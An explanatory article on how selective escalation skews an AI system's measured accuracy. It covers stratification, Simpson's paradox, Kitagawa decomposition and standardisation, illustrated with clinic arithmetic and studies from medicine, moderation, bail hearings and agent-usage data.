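# Judging AI systems that receive only the hard cases: adjusting accuracy for case mix

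## How an AI comes to receive only the hard cases

A referral hospital takes the patients whom local clinics cannot treat. They arrive sicker than the clinics' own patients and more of them die, which can happen even when the hospital has better doctors. In that case, anyone who compared the two on death rates alone would send a seriously ill patient to the wrong place. This is a long-standing problem in medicine, and hospital statisticians have developed methods to adjust death rates for how ill patients were when they arrived.

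An AI system that people consult for advice can end up receiving only the hard cases, because a doctor or a programmer may settle the easy ones alone and bring it the rest. The share it gets right then depends on how hard the cases are as well as on its skill.

*Case mix* is the make-up, by type and difficulty, of the cases that a person, hospital or AI handles. *Escalation* is any route by which a case reaches the AI because a person or a cheaper system did not settle it alone. *Received cases* are the ones the AI got, out of all that arose, and *raw accuracy* is the unadjusted share of received cases that it got right. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that a system answers. Suppose a clinic's doctors see 1,000 patients in a month. They decide 900 cases without help and send the other 100 to an AI, which gets 70 right. The AI's coverage is 10% and its raw accuracy is 70%. We can't infer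 from these figures how it would have done on the other 900, because the doctors did not pick the 100 at random.

### Routes to the AI

In the simplest arrangement, a doctor looks at each case and asks the AI only when unsure. Because the request depends only on the doctor's own doubt, two colleagues with similar patients can send the AI quite different cases.

An organisation can also write a rule that sends only certain cases to the AI. For example, Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes an announcement by Meta, the owner of Facebook, that it had begun using large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for "a second opinion on some content" before taking enforcement action. An AI in that role receives posts the company was already about to act against, and few ordinary ones.

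Cases are also commonly referred when earlier readers disagree. In British breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and if they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where people make a further reading that settles it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 50,000 women from two screening centres and tested an AI tool in place of the second reader; 8,732 cases needed arbitration. An AI arbitrator would receive only the mammograms on which two readers had disagreed.

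The cheaper system that fails to settle a case may itself be an AI. Strong models cost more to run than weak ones, so developers let a weak model do most of the work. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a smaller model, Sonnet or Haiku, runs a task from start to finish and consults the larger Opus when it reaches a decision it cannot reasonably solve. Opus reads the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as adviser. These scores measure finished tasks, not the accuracy of Opus's advice, which concerns only the points at which Haiku consulted it. Developers can also cap the number of consultations per request, and any hard decisions past the cap stay with the smaller model.

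The smaller model does not escalate by difficulty alone. *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, Anthropic's documentation of the same idea in a coding product, describes the timing as "model-driven rather than rule-based". The model tends to consult the adviser when it is about to settle on a plan, when it keeps hitting the same error, and when it thinks it has finished. A recurring error suggests difficulty, but the other two occasions arise in easy tasks too, so the adviser will also see a fair number of ordinary cases. Users do some of this sorting themselves. Anthropic (2026) found in its March *Economic Index* report that they switch between weaker and stronger models according to the task, and that this pattern is about twice as strong among customers who use its programming interface.

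### The reverse arrangement

Many organisations do the opposite, giving AI the routine work and people the rest. In customer service, for example, Clark's *Where AI Wins* describes AI handling order status, appointment scheduling and common questions, while human agents take complaints and sensitive matters. Comparing their raw accuracy then favours the AI, because it gets the easier cases.

A failed first attempt can also make a case harder before it is handed over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an AI conducted customer-service chats and people took some of them over. Chats that people took over because the AI had reached a technical limit lasted longer than chats that people had handled throughout, but showed no detectable difference in customer ratings or rates of repeat contact. When people took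 over because a monitoring algorithm had detected frustration or scepticism, they were much less able to restore the quality of the service. An angry customer is a hard case, and some of the anger in these chats came from the AI's failed attempt, much as a hospital may receive a patient whom earlier treatment has made worse.

Computer scientists study a version of the reverse arrangement under the name *selective prediction*: a system answers where its answer is likely to be reliable and otherwise abstains or defers to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, worked with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where the task is to say whether an animal is present. For each photograph *x*, a group of AI models produces a score *m(x)* between 0 and 1, which expresses confidence that there is an animal. The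 system defers to a person if

θ₁ ≤ *m(x)* ≤ θ₂

and otherwise uses the AI's answer. The researchers tried out pairs of thresholds and looked for the highest combined accuracy at a given limit on the share of photographs deferred. They settled on deferring 1%, which puts the AI's coverage at 99%. On the researchers' data the AI alone was right 97.2% of the time and individual people 96.1%. Under this system, however, people would no longer see the full range of photographs. Their whole workload would come from the band of scores in which the AI was likelier to err than they were.

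Breast screening shows a milder form of the same shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated what would have happened had an AI replaced one of the two human readers. Human screening reads would have fallen by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitration reads would have risen by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Arbitration would have grown from 3% of all human reading to more than 8%. If a department's error rate per image rose after such a change, the reason might be that a larger share of the images it read were disputed.

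An AI can also move from one arrangement to the other, as Meta's moderation models have. They started out giving second opinions and now do much of the bulk work, so their raw accuracy before and after the change would be measured on two different workloads. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that language models have taken over roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests and that the company wants to pass 90% for some types of content. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people handle "the most nuanced, complex, and high-stakes decisions". Meta also reports that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether both judged the same posts.

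### When people consult an AI

People are likely to bring an AI hard cases if they ask for help when they are unsure. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) partly supports this idea. In the experiment, 200 Americans planned four events and could press a button to get advice from a chatbot. Before each task, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. In the fitted model, one standard deviation more self-confidence cut the odds of asking by a factor of about five, and one standard deviation more confidence in the AI raised them by about as much. So people may not bring a task they find hard to the AI if they doubt it would do any better.

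Feeling unsure is also a rough guide to difficulty. Among participants who declined the advice, the more confident ones wrote slightly more complete plans, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relation. Participants asked for advice on 81% of tasks, and 126 of the 200 asked every time. When advice takes one click, people may send the AI nearly every case, with little selection.

Users' choices about when to consult an AI can have a larger effect on which cases it receives when access takes effort. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a forecasting game played by 69 participants as part of a university course assignment. In ten of the rounds, participants could see a recommendation attributed to a personal AI if they typed in a code before time ran out. They obtained the advice in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code, but in only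 24.6% with a ten-character code, where half of the rounds also had a tighter time limit. Much of this drop came from failed attempts, since the share of rounds in which participants tried to get the advice fell only from 53.6% to 42.4%. The forecasting tasks came in a fixed order, so the task changed along with the code, and the experiment cannot show whether people persisted on the harder tasks.

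Participants differed widely in how often they used the AI. Twenty of the 69 never obtained its advice in those ten rounds, and three obtained it every time. If everyone had been equally likely to consult it in the two rounds with the shortest code, about 34 participants would have done so in exactly one of them. Only 12 did, and most consulted it in both or neither. The cases an AI receives will therefore lean towards the problems its habitual users have, which need not be the hardest.

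Stakes also affect how often people consult an AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants six questions about obscure visual details in films and offered them an AI whose answers were nearly always wrong. Participants consulted it on an average of 5.44 questions when nothing was at stake, and 4.93 when a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten. In a further experiment, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, the average dropped more, from 5.27 to 4.53. The questions and the AI were the same with and without the money, but all the questions were hard, so the experiments don't show whether stakes affect hard and easy questions differently.

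### Whether consulted cases are harder in practice

Few studies of real work compare the cases people bring to an AI with the cases they handle themselves, and most of the evidence is indirect.

There is little evidence from medicine that AI systems receive only the hard cases. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) gathered 90 diary entries from users of a clinical AI assistant. Treatment advice came up in 47 entries and disease details or differential diagnosis (working out which of several conditions fits the symptoms) in 46, but 31 mentioned private study and 16 exam preparation, so the assistant was not receiving only difficult patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians who triggered an AI tool often had longer visits, which may equally be because their patients were harder to treat or because they spent time reading the advice.

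*First, do NOHARM* (2025) builds a medical test from cases that were hard enough to refer, using written questions from generalist physicians to specialists. A score on it describes performance where a generalist wanted help, which is narrower than performance in general practice. The same work included a study that randomly assigned access to AI among 101 physicians, and some of those with access chose not to use it.

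The evidence from programming is better but less straightforward. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked software developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in METR's earlier experiment also reported holding back work that felt too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI.

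These tasks are hard, or at least long, for the developer, but they may well be easy for the AI, which would be why the developer wants its help. People in this position choose tasks by expected benefit, the difference between what they can do alone and what they think they can do with help. That difference can be large even when the task is easy for the AI.

Records of everyday use suggest something similar. In its January *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) estimated from conversations on its chat site that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 19 hours. On METR's fixed set of tasks, the equivalent figure was two hours. Anthropic attributes part of the gap to selection, since users bring tasks that they are "more confident will work". But the gap is a poor measure of that selection, because users also break long jobs into steps and correct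 the model as they go, and Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. Measured by the education they required, the tasks users brought were harder than average, at an estimated 14.4 years compared with 13.2 for work across the economy. Yet Claude's success rate was only a little lower on college-level tasks (66%) than on those below high-school level (70%). Difficulty for people only partly matches difficulty for an AI, and an AI's raw accuracy falls when cases are hard for the AI.

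Some reasons for escalating a case are recorded. If a rule refers every scan on which two readers disagreed, an analyst can look up the disagreement later and adjust for it. But a doctor may also consult the AI because a patient looks wrong in some way that never goes into the notes. The result is *unrecorded selection*, in which the reason for escalation affects how hard the case is but does not appear in the data. Two patients with identical records may then differ in whatever led the doctor to refer one of them to the AI.

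## What selection does to an accuracy figure

Selection can badly distort an accuracy figure even when every reason for the selection is recorded. Suppose a clinic labels each case routine or hard, and an analyst can look up the label later. Each group is a *stratum*, a set of cases that the analyst treats as equally difficult for comparison. In one month the clinic has 1,000 cases, 800 routine and 200 hard. Its doctors, working alone, are right on 98% of routine cases and 60% of hard ones. The AI they consult is right on 99% and 70%, so it is more accurate than the doctors on both.

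The doctors send the AI 20 routine cases and 160 hard ones, and settle the rest themselves.

| | Routine cases | Hard cases | Expected right answers | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 160 | 131.8 of 180 | 73.2% |
| Doctors | 780 | 40 | 788.4 of 820 | 96.1% |

The AI's accuracy looks 23 percentage points lower than the doctors'. If a manager withdrew it for that reason, there would be about 16 more mistakes a month, because the doctors would get only 115.6 of the AI's 180 cases right.

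Raw accuracy is a weighted average. If *w*ₛ is the share of a system's cases that fall in stratum *s*, and *a*ₛ is the system's accuracy in that stratum, then its raw accuracy is

*A* = Σₛ *w*ₛ *a*ₛ

For the AI, this comes to (20/180 × 0.99) + (160/180 × 0.70) = 0.732. The accuracies (0.99 and 0.70) reflect the AI's skill, but the shares (20/180 and 160/180) depend on which cases the doctors chose to send. Demographers build crude rates the same way. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* expresses a population's overall survival as the sum of each group's share times its survival, where the groups might be age groups.

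The clinic's reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because difficulty affects accuracy much more than skill does. The AI is 10 points more accurate than the doctors on hard cases, but accuracy drops by about 30 points or more for both between routine and hard cases, and 89% of the AI's cases are hard, compared with 5% of the doctors'.

If the AI takes mostly easy cases instead, the same arithmetic makes it look better than it is. Suppose a worse AI, right on 97% of routine cases and 50% of hard ones, handles the 780 routine and 40 hard cases, and the doctors take the other 180. The AI then scores 94.7% and the doctors 64.2%, although the doctors are more accurate on both kinds of case.

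The example assumes that the doctors pick cases at random within each group. If they sent the AI the hardest of the hard cases, its 70% would be too low, and sorting the cases into two groups would remove only some of the distortion.

### Which measures move

Accuracy is one of several measures of a predictive model, and selection affects them differently. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases (patients who have a disease, say) that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. All three measure *discrimination*, which is how well the model separates positives from negatives. *Calibration* is how well the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 30%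 of the cases to which it gives a 30% risk turn out positive.

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated how performance measures change when an analyst sees the outcomes of only some cases. They generated 10,000 artificial cases and gave a model the exact probability of a positive outcome for each. The model still made errors because the outcomes were partly chance. Its true sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were all 0.75, and its AUROC was 0.84.

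In one version, the analyst was more likely to see hard cases, which the model gave probabilities near 50%. Measured sensitivity fell to 0.63 and AUROC to 0.68. When the analyst was more likely to see easy cases, they rose to 0.85 and 0.91. The model was the same in both versions, and it stayed calibrated because choosing cases by their features does not change how often cases with given features turn out positive. When hard cases dominated, however, calibration was harder to measure for confident predictions because few of them remained.

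Selection by outcome had the opposite effect. When the analyst saw every negative case but only half of the positives, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC did not change. Sensitivity, for example, depends only on positive cases, and removing a random half of them doesn't change the share flagged. But calibration worsened, and the model appeared to overestimate risk. The share of flagged cases that were positive also fell, from 0.75 to 0.61. Accuracy stayed at 0.75, but only because sensitivity and specificity happened to be equal.

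Corbin and colleagues used hospital records to simulate a tool that advises clinicians against ordering blood tests with predictable results. If clinicians follow the advice, the hospital gets results only for tests that were hard for the model to predict. The AUROC on those tests understated the true figure by up to 20%, which the researchers thought could lead a hospital to scrap a working tool. Their remedy relies on withholding some alerts at random.

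An analyst therefore needs to know what kind of selection to expect. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025), this depends on whether a model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects.

Prognostic models usually predict an effect from its causes, such as heart attacks over the next ten years from age and diabetes. A diabetes clinic sees different patients from a general practice, but two people with the same risk factors should face the same risk in either place. A model that is well calibrated in one therefore stays well calibrated in the other. Its discrimination changes, because discrimination depends on how many patients have risks near 50%.

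Diagnostic models usually infer a disease from the symptoms it causes. A referral hospital sees more people with the disease, but the disease looks much the same there, so a model's sensitivity and specificity stay about the same while its risk estimates become miscalibrated. Suppose a test flags 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. In a general practice where 10% of patients are sick, a quarter of those flagged have the disease. In a hospital where half are sick, three-quarters of those flagged have it. A model that gave flagged patients a 25% risk would be right in the practice but would greatly underestimate the risk in the hospital.

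The same test's raw accuracy also changes, from 72% in the practice to 80% in the hospital. This is why Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) say in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracy directly between samples is generally not meaningful when the condition is more common in one than in the other.

Some evidence supports the distinction between prognosis and diagnosis. Van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 studies that had tested 342 cardiovascular models on new patients. The relative change in AUROC between the original study and the new one had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the reanalysis couldn't test the part of the theory about calibration because the review had no usable figures on it. Other reviews, however, have found that the sensitivity and specificity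 of diagnostic models vary with how common the disease is, possibly because many of these models also use causes of disease, such as age.

An AI that diagnoses escalated cases may not follow the diagnostic pattern, which assumes that only the share of patients with the disease changes. A doctor who escalates a scan because it looks ambiguous is selecting by its appearance, which the AI also sees. This is close to the simulation in which the analyst saw mostly hard cases, so we should expect discrimination to fall and calibration to hold. If the doctor instead relies on a sign of the disease that the AI cannot see, such as how the patient walked into the room, calibration can fail as well.

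### Four questions about the same AI

Whether 73.2% is misleading depends on what someone wants to know. The clinic might ask any of four questions about its AI:

- How often is it wrong on the cases it receives?
- How often would it be wrong if it received every case?
- Does it do better on the cases it receives than the doctors would?
- Would it help to send it slightly more cases, or slightly fewer?

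Raw accuracy is the right figure for questions about the cases the AI receives. A doctor reading the AI's reply to an escalated case needs to know how far to trust it, and without further details about the case, the best estimate is 73.2%. The adjusted figure for the clinic's whole caseload is 93.2% (the next section explains the calculation), and a doctor who relied on it would check too few of the AI's answers. Whoever decides how many staff should review the AI's work also needs the raw figure. The raw figure stays valid only while doctors keep escalating the same sort of case. It also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm.

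A health service considering having an AI read every case needs to know how accurate it would be on all of them. So does a buyer choosing between two AIs that have worked in different hospitals. The cases an AI has already received may be a poor guide. In the clinic, the AI answered only 20 routine cases, but routine cases make up 80% of the full caseload. One more error among those 20 would lower its measured accuracy on routine cases by 5 points and its estimated accuracy on the full caseload by 4.

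To decide whether escalation is worthwhile at all, the clinic's manager has to compare the AI with the doctors on the same 180 cases. The AI gets 73.2% of them right and the doctors would get 64.2%, a gain of 9 points. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this quantity for systems in which an AI handles most cases and defers the rest to a person. There, the average treatment effect on the deferred is the person's accuracy on the deferred cases minus the accuracy the AI would have had on them.

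They also prove that overall accuracy, which researchers usually report, gives a different number. The rise in overall accuracy equals the effect on deferred cases multiplied by the share of cases deferred. In the clinic, where cases go to the doctors first and the AI second, the 9-point gain applies to 18% of cases, so overall accuracy rises by 1.6 points. A small overall gain may mean that the AI helps little, or that it helps a lot on a few cases.

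The manager cannot easily find out that the doctors would have scored 64.2%, because they did not finish the cases they sent to the AI. The comparison is easier when the AI defers to people, because a developer can usually run the AI on the deferred cases afterwards and compare its answers with the people's. The analyst can then also look at separate groups of cases. In a chest X-ray dataset that Palomba and colleagues used, deferring to a person raised accuracy on deferred images of male patients by up to 26 points. The gains for female patients were smaller, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero.

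Whoever sets the escalation rule needs to know the gain from sending additional cases, which here differs from the average gain of 9 points on the cases already sent. The clinic's doctors still keep 40 hard cases, and sending those to the AI as well would produce 4 more right answers. Sending the 780 routine cases would produce about 8 more, or one for every hundred consultations, which may not be worth the doctors' time.

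If a numerical score decides which cases move on, an analyst can estimate the effect of handing over a borderline case without knowing what the first party would have said. Cases just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, except that a different party answered them, so the jump in accuracy at the cutoff is the estimate. This method, called a *regression discontinuity design*, is standard in economics and medicine. It assumes that each party's expected accuracy changes smoothly around the cutoff, which an analyst can sometimes disprove but can never confirm.

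Deferring cases to people can raise accuracy on average but lower it for cases at the cutoff. On artificial data, Palomba and colleagues set the AI's coverage to 20%, so that people handled the other 80% of cases. People were more accurate than the AI across all the deferred cases but about 36 points less accurate at the cutoff, so the system was deferring too much. Combined accuracy was highest when the AI's coverage was between 40% and 50%, where the researchers detected no effect at the cutoff. On real data, most of their estimates at the cutoff were also indistinguishable from zero, partly because few test cases lay near it. The method requires a score for each case, so it can't be used in a clinic whose doctors escalate on a hunch.

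### The advice and the decision

So far the AI's answer has counted as final. Often, though, an AI advises and a person decides, and the advice can be much more or less accurate than the decision.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure to treat. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and a patient may have any combination of them. Each clinician handled three cases without help and six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of each cause. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to pick out the AI's wrong predictions, and added a few correct ones because no real filter would be perfect. They randomly assigned some clinicians to see all the predictions.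 The others saw a message in place of each selected prediction, saying that the model deferred to them.

On the conditions with these mostly wrong predictions, the results were as follows.

| | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Only about 11% of these predictions were correct, yet the clinicians who saw them chose the right treatment half the time. They resisted much of the bad advice, but it still lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points. An analyst would need the clinicians' figure to avoid being far too pessimistic about the patients' treatment, and the AI's figure to learn how bad the advice was.

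Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. The AI had given no advice on these conditions, so a record of its advice would contain no errors there, yet its presence still changed the clinicians' decisions. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it meant no such thing. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was.

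This affects the comparison between the AI and the person on received cases. Researchers often estimate how a combined system would perform by collecting answers from people and the AI separately, then simulating who would handle each case. The estimate is accurate only if people do as well on cases the AI has passed to them as they would without the AI. In this trial they did worse, at least on missed treatments. The effect may fade with experience, since missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

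*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected hearings, the judge received a recommendation from an algorithm that scores an arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. The judge's decision matched the algorithm's in about 70% of hearings without the recommendation and about 75% with it, but the recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it.

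Courts have their own selection problem because nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released without it. The judge's error rate is therefore unknown both with and without the algorithm. A randomised trial can still show whether the algorithm's advice helps, because the difference between the two rates can be calculated. The number of people wrongly made to post bail is the number who would have behaved well if released without it, minus the number who were released and did behave well. Only the second number is on record, but randomisation makes the first the same proportion, on average, in both groups of hearings, so it cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other.

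### Splitting a change over time

Raw accuracy is also a poor guide to whether an AI is improving, since users may change which cases they send it. Suppose that a year later the clinic's doctors have grown used to the AI and send it 120 routine cases and 180 hard ones, and that an update has lowered its accuracy on hard cases from 70% to 65%. Its raw accuracy still rises from 73.2% to 78.6%.

Demographers have a standard way to divide such a change, which Paglino (2026), in *The groupwise decomposition*, traces to a 1955 paper by Kitagawa. With 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one, the change *A*₁ − *A*₀ is the sum of two parts:

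case mix: Σₛ (*w*₁ₛ − *w*₀ₛ) × (*a*₀ₛ + *a*₁ₛ)/2

performance: Σₛ (*a*₁ₛ − *a*₀ₛ) × (*w*₀ₛ + *w*₁ₛ)/2

The case-mix part is calculated by letting the shares change while holding accuracy in each stratum at its average over the two periods. The performance part is calculated by letting accuracy change while holding the shares at their average. In the clinic, the easier case mix added 9.1 points to accuracy and worse performance subtracted 3.7, for the observed rise of 5.4.

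The averaging deals with an overlap between the two parts. If the analyst held the first year's figures fixed throughout, case mix would account for 8.4 points and performance for −4.4, with 1.4 left over because the AI got worse at hard cases as they became a smaller share of its work. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* notes that Kitagawa also offered a three-part version, which reports this interaction separately, while the two-part version divides it equally between case mix and performance.

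The formula can compare two systems as well as two periods. In the first year, the AI's accuracy was 22.9 points lower than the doctors'. Case mix accounts for a 28.1-point deficit, partly offset by the AI's 5.2-point advantage in performance.

Hospitals use the same split. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk* covers a specialist maternity centre in Kazakhstan, where combined fetal and infant mortality fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality within birthweight bands accounted for a fall of 8.01, and a less favourable mix of birthweights for a rise of 0.45, so the change in the crude rate slightly understated the centre's improvement.

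When the researchers compared groups of years instead of two single years, the total fall was 5.56, of which 4.65 came from changes within the bands and 0.91 from the change in case mix. The case-mix contribution had the opposite sign in the single-year comparison. The main finding held, but some bands contained few births, and a small case-mix effect can easily depend on which years the analyst picks.

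Reporting the parts in points is safer than reporting them as percentages of the change. The maternity researchers withdrew their earlier claim that about 95% of the improvement came from within the bands, because they had reached it by ignoring the minus sign on one part. Keeping the signs can also produce odd percentages. In *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024*, changes in risk within age groups account for 178.7% of the rise in cases and changes in the population's age structure for −78.7%.

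*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a version that needs no strata, for machine-learning models, which may use hundreds of features. In one example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. The method divides such a drop into three parts, which are due to: an increase in hard cases of a familiar kind, a changed relationship between people's features and their employment, and kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data.

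The method can measure a changed relationship only on cases common to both places. To find them, Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which place a case came from, and give the most weight to cases it cannot reliably classify. Likewise, if the clinic's AI had received no routine cases in the first year, nobody could say whether it had since improved on them.

The performance part can also include unrecorded changes in case mix. If the doctors began sending harder cases within the hard stratum, the AI's accuracy there would fall, and the formula would count this as worse performance. Cai and colleagues list unrecorded factors as one reason the relationship between features and outcomes may appear to change.

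### A change in how people use an agent

Companies that publish figures on how people use their AI face the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

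Anthropic offers two hypotheses for the decline. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. Both would change the case mix without changing what the agent can do. But Anthropic says of the various influences on the figure, "We can't measure these changes in isolation."

New users alone could explain the drop. In early January, one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. If the number of users doubled, and the new users used the agent as often as existing users but never for that long, the share would fall to one in two thousand. The 99.9th percentile would then drop even if no existing user had changed anything. Kitagawa's formula applies to the share of stretches longer than 45 minutes, but not to the percentile, because a percentile is not a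 weighted average of its groups' percentiles. Anthropic could test both of its explanations by calculating that share separately for old and new users, and for hobby and work projects.

The same doubt applies to the rise before January. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across several model releases, and infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks, and the product was changing.

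Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025. That rate covers only the highest of four complexity levels, so a shift towards easier levels could not have caused the increase, though the tasks within the top level may still have changed. Over the same period, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That average is not limited to one complexity level, so easier sessions could have lowered it.

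Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) includes a breakdown by kind of work that the February figures lack. Between October 2025 and April 2026, sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of an average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. A shift toward more valuable kinds of work cannot fully explain this rise, because value also rose within kinds of work, by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it.

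## Putting systems on a common case mix

A fair comparison of the clinic's AI and its doctors must use the same mix of cases for both. Demographers developed a way to do this in the nineteenth century, to compare deaths in places with different age distributions. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes an argument at the Statistical Society of London. In December 1843 the reformer Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing districts by their average age at death. But a healthy district with many children can have a low average, because more of the people who might die are young. The actuary Neison pointed this out in January 1844 and proposed recalculating each average as if the district had London's age distribution. He had apparently devised both of the methods below since Chadwick's proposal.

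### Direct and indirect standardisation

*Direct standardisation* applies a system's accuracy in each stratum to one common case mix. If *c*ₛ is the share of the common mix that falls in stratum *s*, and *a*ₛ is the system's accuracy there, its standardised accuracy is

Σₛ *c*ₛ *a*ₛ

This is the formula for raw accuracy with the system's own shares replaced by shares that are the same for everyone. In the clinic, the obvious common mix is the full caseload, which is 80% routine and 20% hard. On that mix the AI scores (0.8 × 0.99) + (0.2 × 0.70) = 93.2%, and the doctors score (0.8 × 0.98) + (0.2 × 0.60) = 90.4%. The AI trails the doctors by 23 points in raw accuracy but leads them by 2.8 points on the common mix.

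*Indirect standardisation* leaves the system's cases as they are and divides its observed errors by the errors a reference group would be expected to make on the same cases. If *O* is the system's number of errors, *n*ₛ is the number of cases it received in stratum *s*, and *r*ₛ is the reference group's error rate there, the ratio is

*O* / Σₛ *n*ₛ *r*ₛ

With the doctors as the reference group, the expected number of errors on the AI's cases is (20 × 0.02) + (160 × 0.40) = 64.4. The AI makes 48.2, so its ratio of actual to expected errors is 0.75, which means it makes about a quarter fewer errors than the doctors would have made. Hospital statisticians use the same calculation for deaths, call it the *standardised mortality ratio*, and usually multiply it by 100. A hospital with a ratio of 120 has had 20% more deaths than expected for patients like its own.

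The directly standardised figure estimates how accurate the AI would be if it received every case, while the ratio from indirect standardisation shows whether it does better than the doctors would on the cases it receives. Indirect standardisation needs less information about the AI, because the clinic only has to know its total number of errors and how many cases of each kind it received. For direct standardisation, the clinic must also know which kind of case each error was on.

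Suppose a second clinic, with the same kinds of case, uses a different AI. This AI is less accurate than the first AI on both kinds, at 97% on routine cases and 65% on hard ones, but it receives 100 routine cases and 80 hard ones.

| | Routine cases | Hard cases | Raw accuracy | Accuracy on the full mix | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 20 | 160 | 73.2% | 93.2% | 0.75 |
| Second AI | 100 | 80 | 82.8% | 90.6% | 0.91 |
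| Doctors | 780 | 40 | 96.1% | 90.4% | 1.00 |

A buyer who looked at raw accuracy would choose the second AI, and both adjusted figures correctly favour the first.

The first AI would win on any common mix because it is better at both kinds of case. Often, though, each system is better at one kind, and the ranking depends on the mix. For example, a third AI might be right on 95% of routine cases and 70% of hard ones. On the clinic's full mix it would score 90.0%, slightly below the second AI's 90.6%, but on a mix of half routine and half hard cases it would score 82.5%, above the second AI's 81.0%. A buyer should therefore standardise to the mix of cases they expect.

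Zubizarreta, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Quality Measurement of Health Care Providers*, found that the choice of target can change rankings a great deal. They ranked 600 American cancer practices by estimated one-year survival for particular kinds of patient, including a white woman in her late seventies with advanced pancreatic cancer and a Black woman who was otherwise identical. Between these two rankings, 71% of the practices moved by at least 60 places, and 42 moved from the top fifth to the bottom fifth or the reverse. Some of this movement is probably noise, since half of the practices had 112 patients or fewer.

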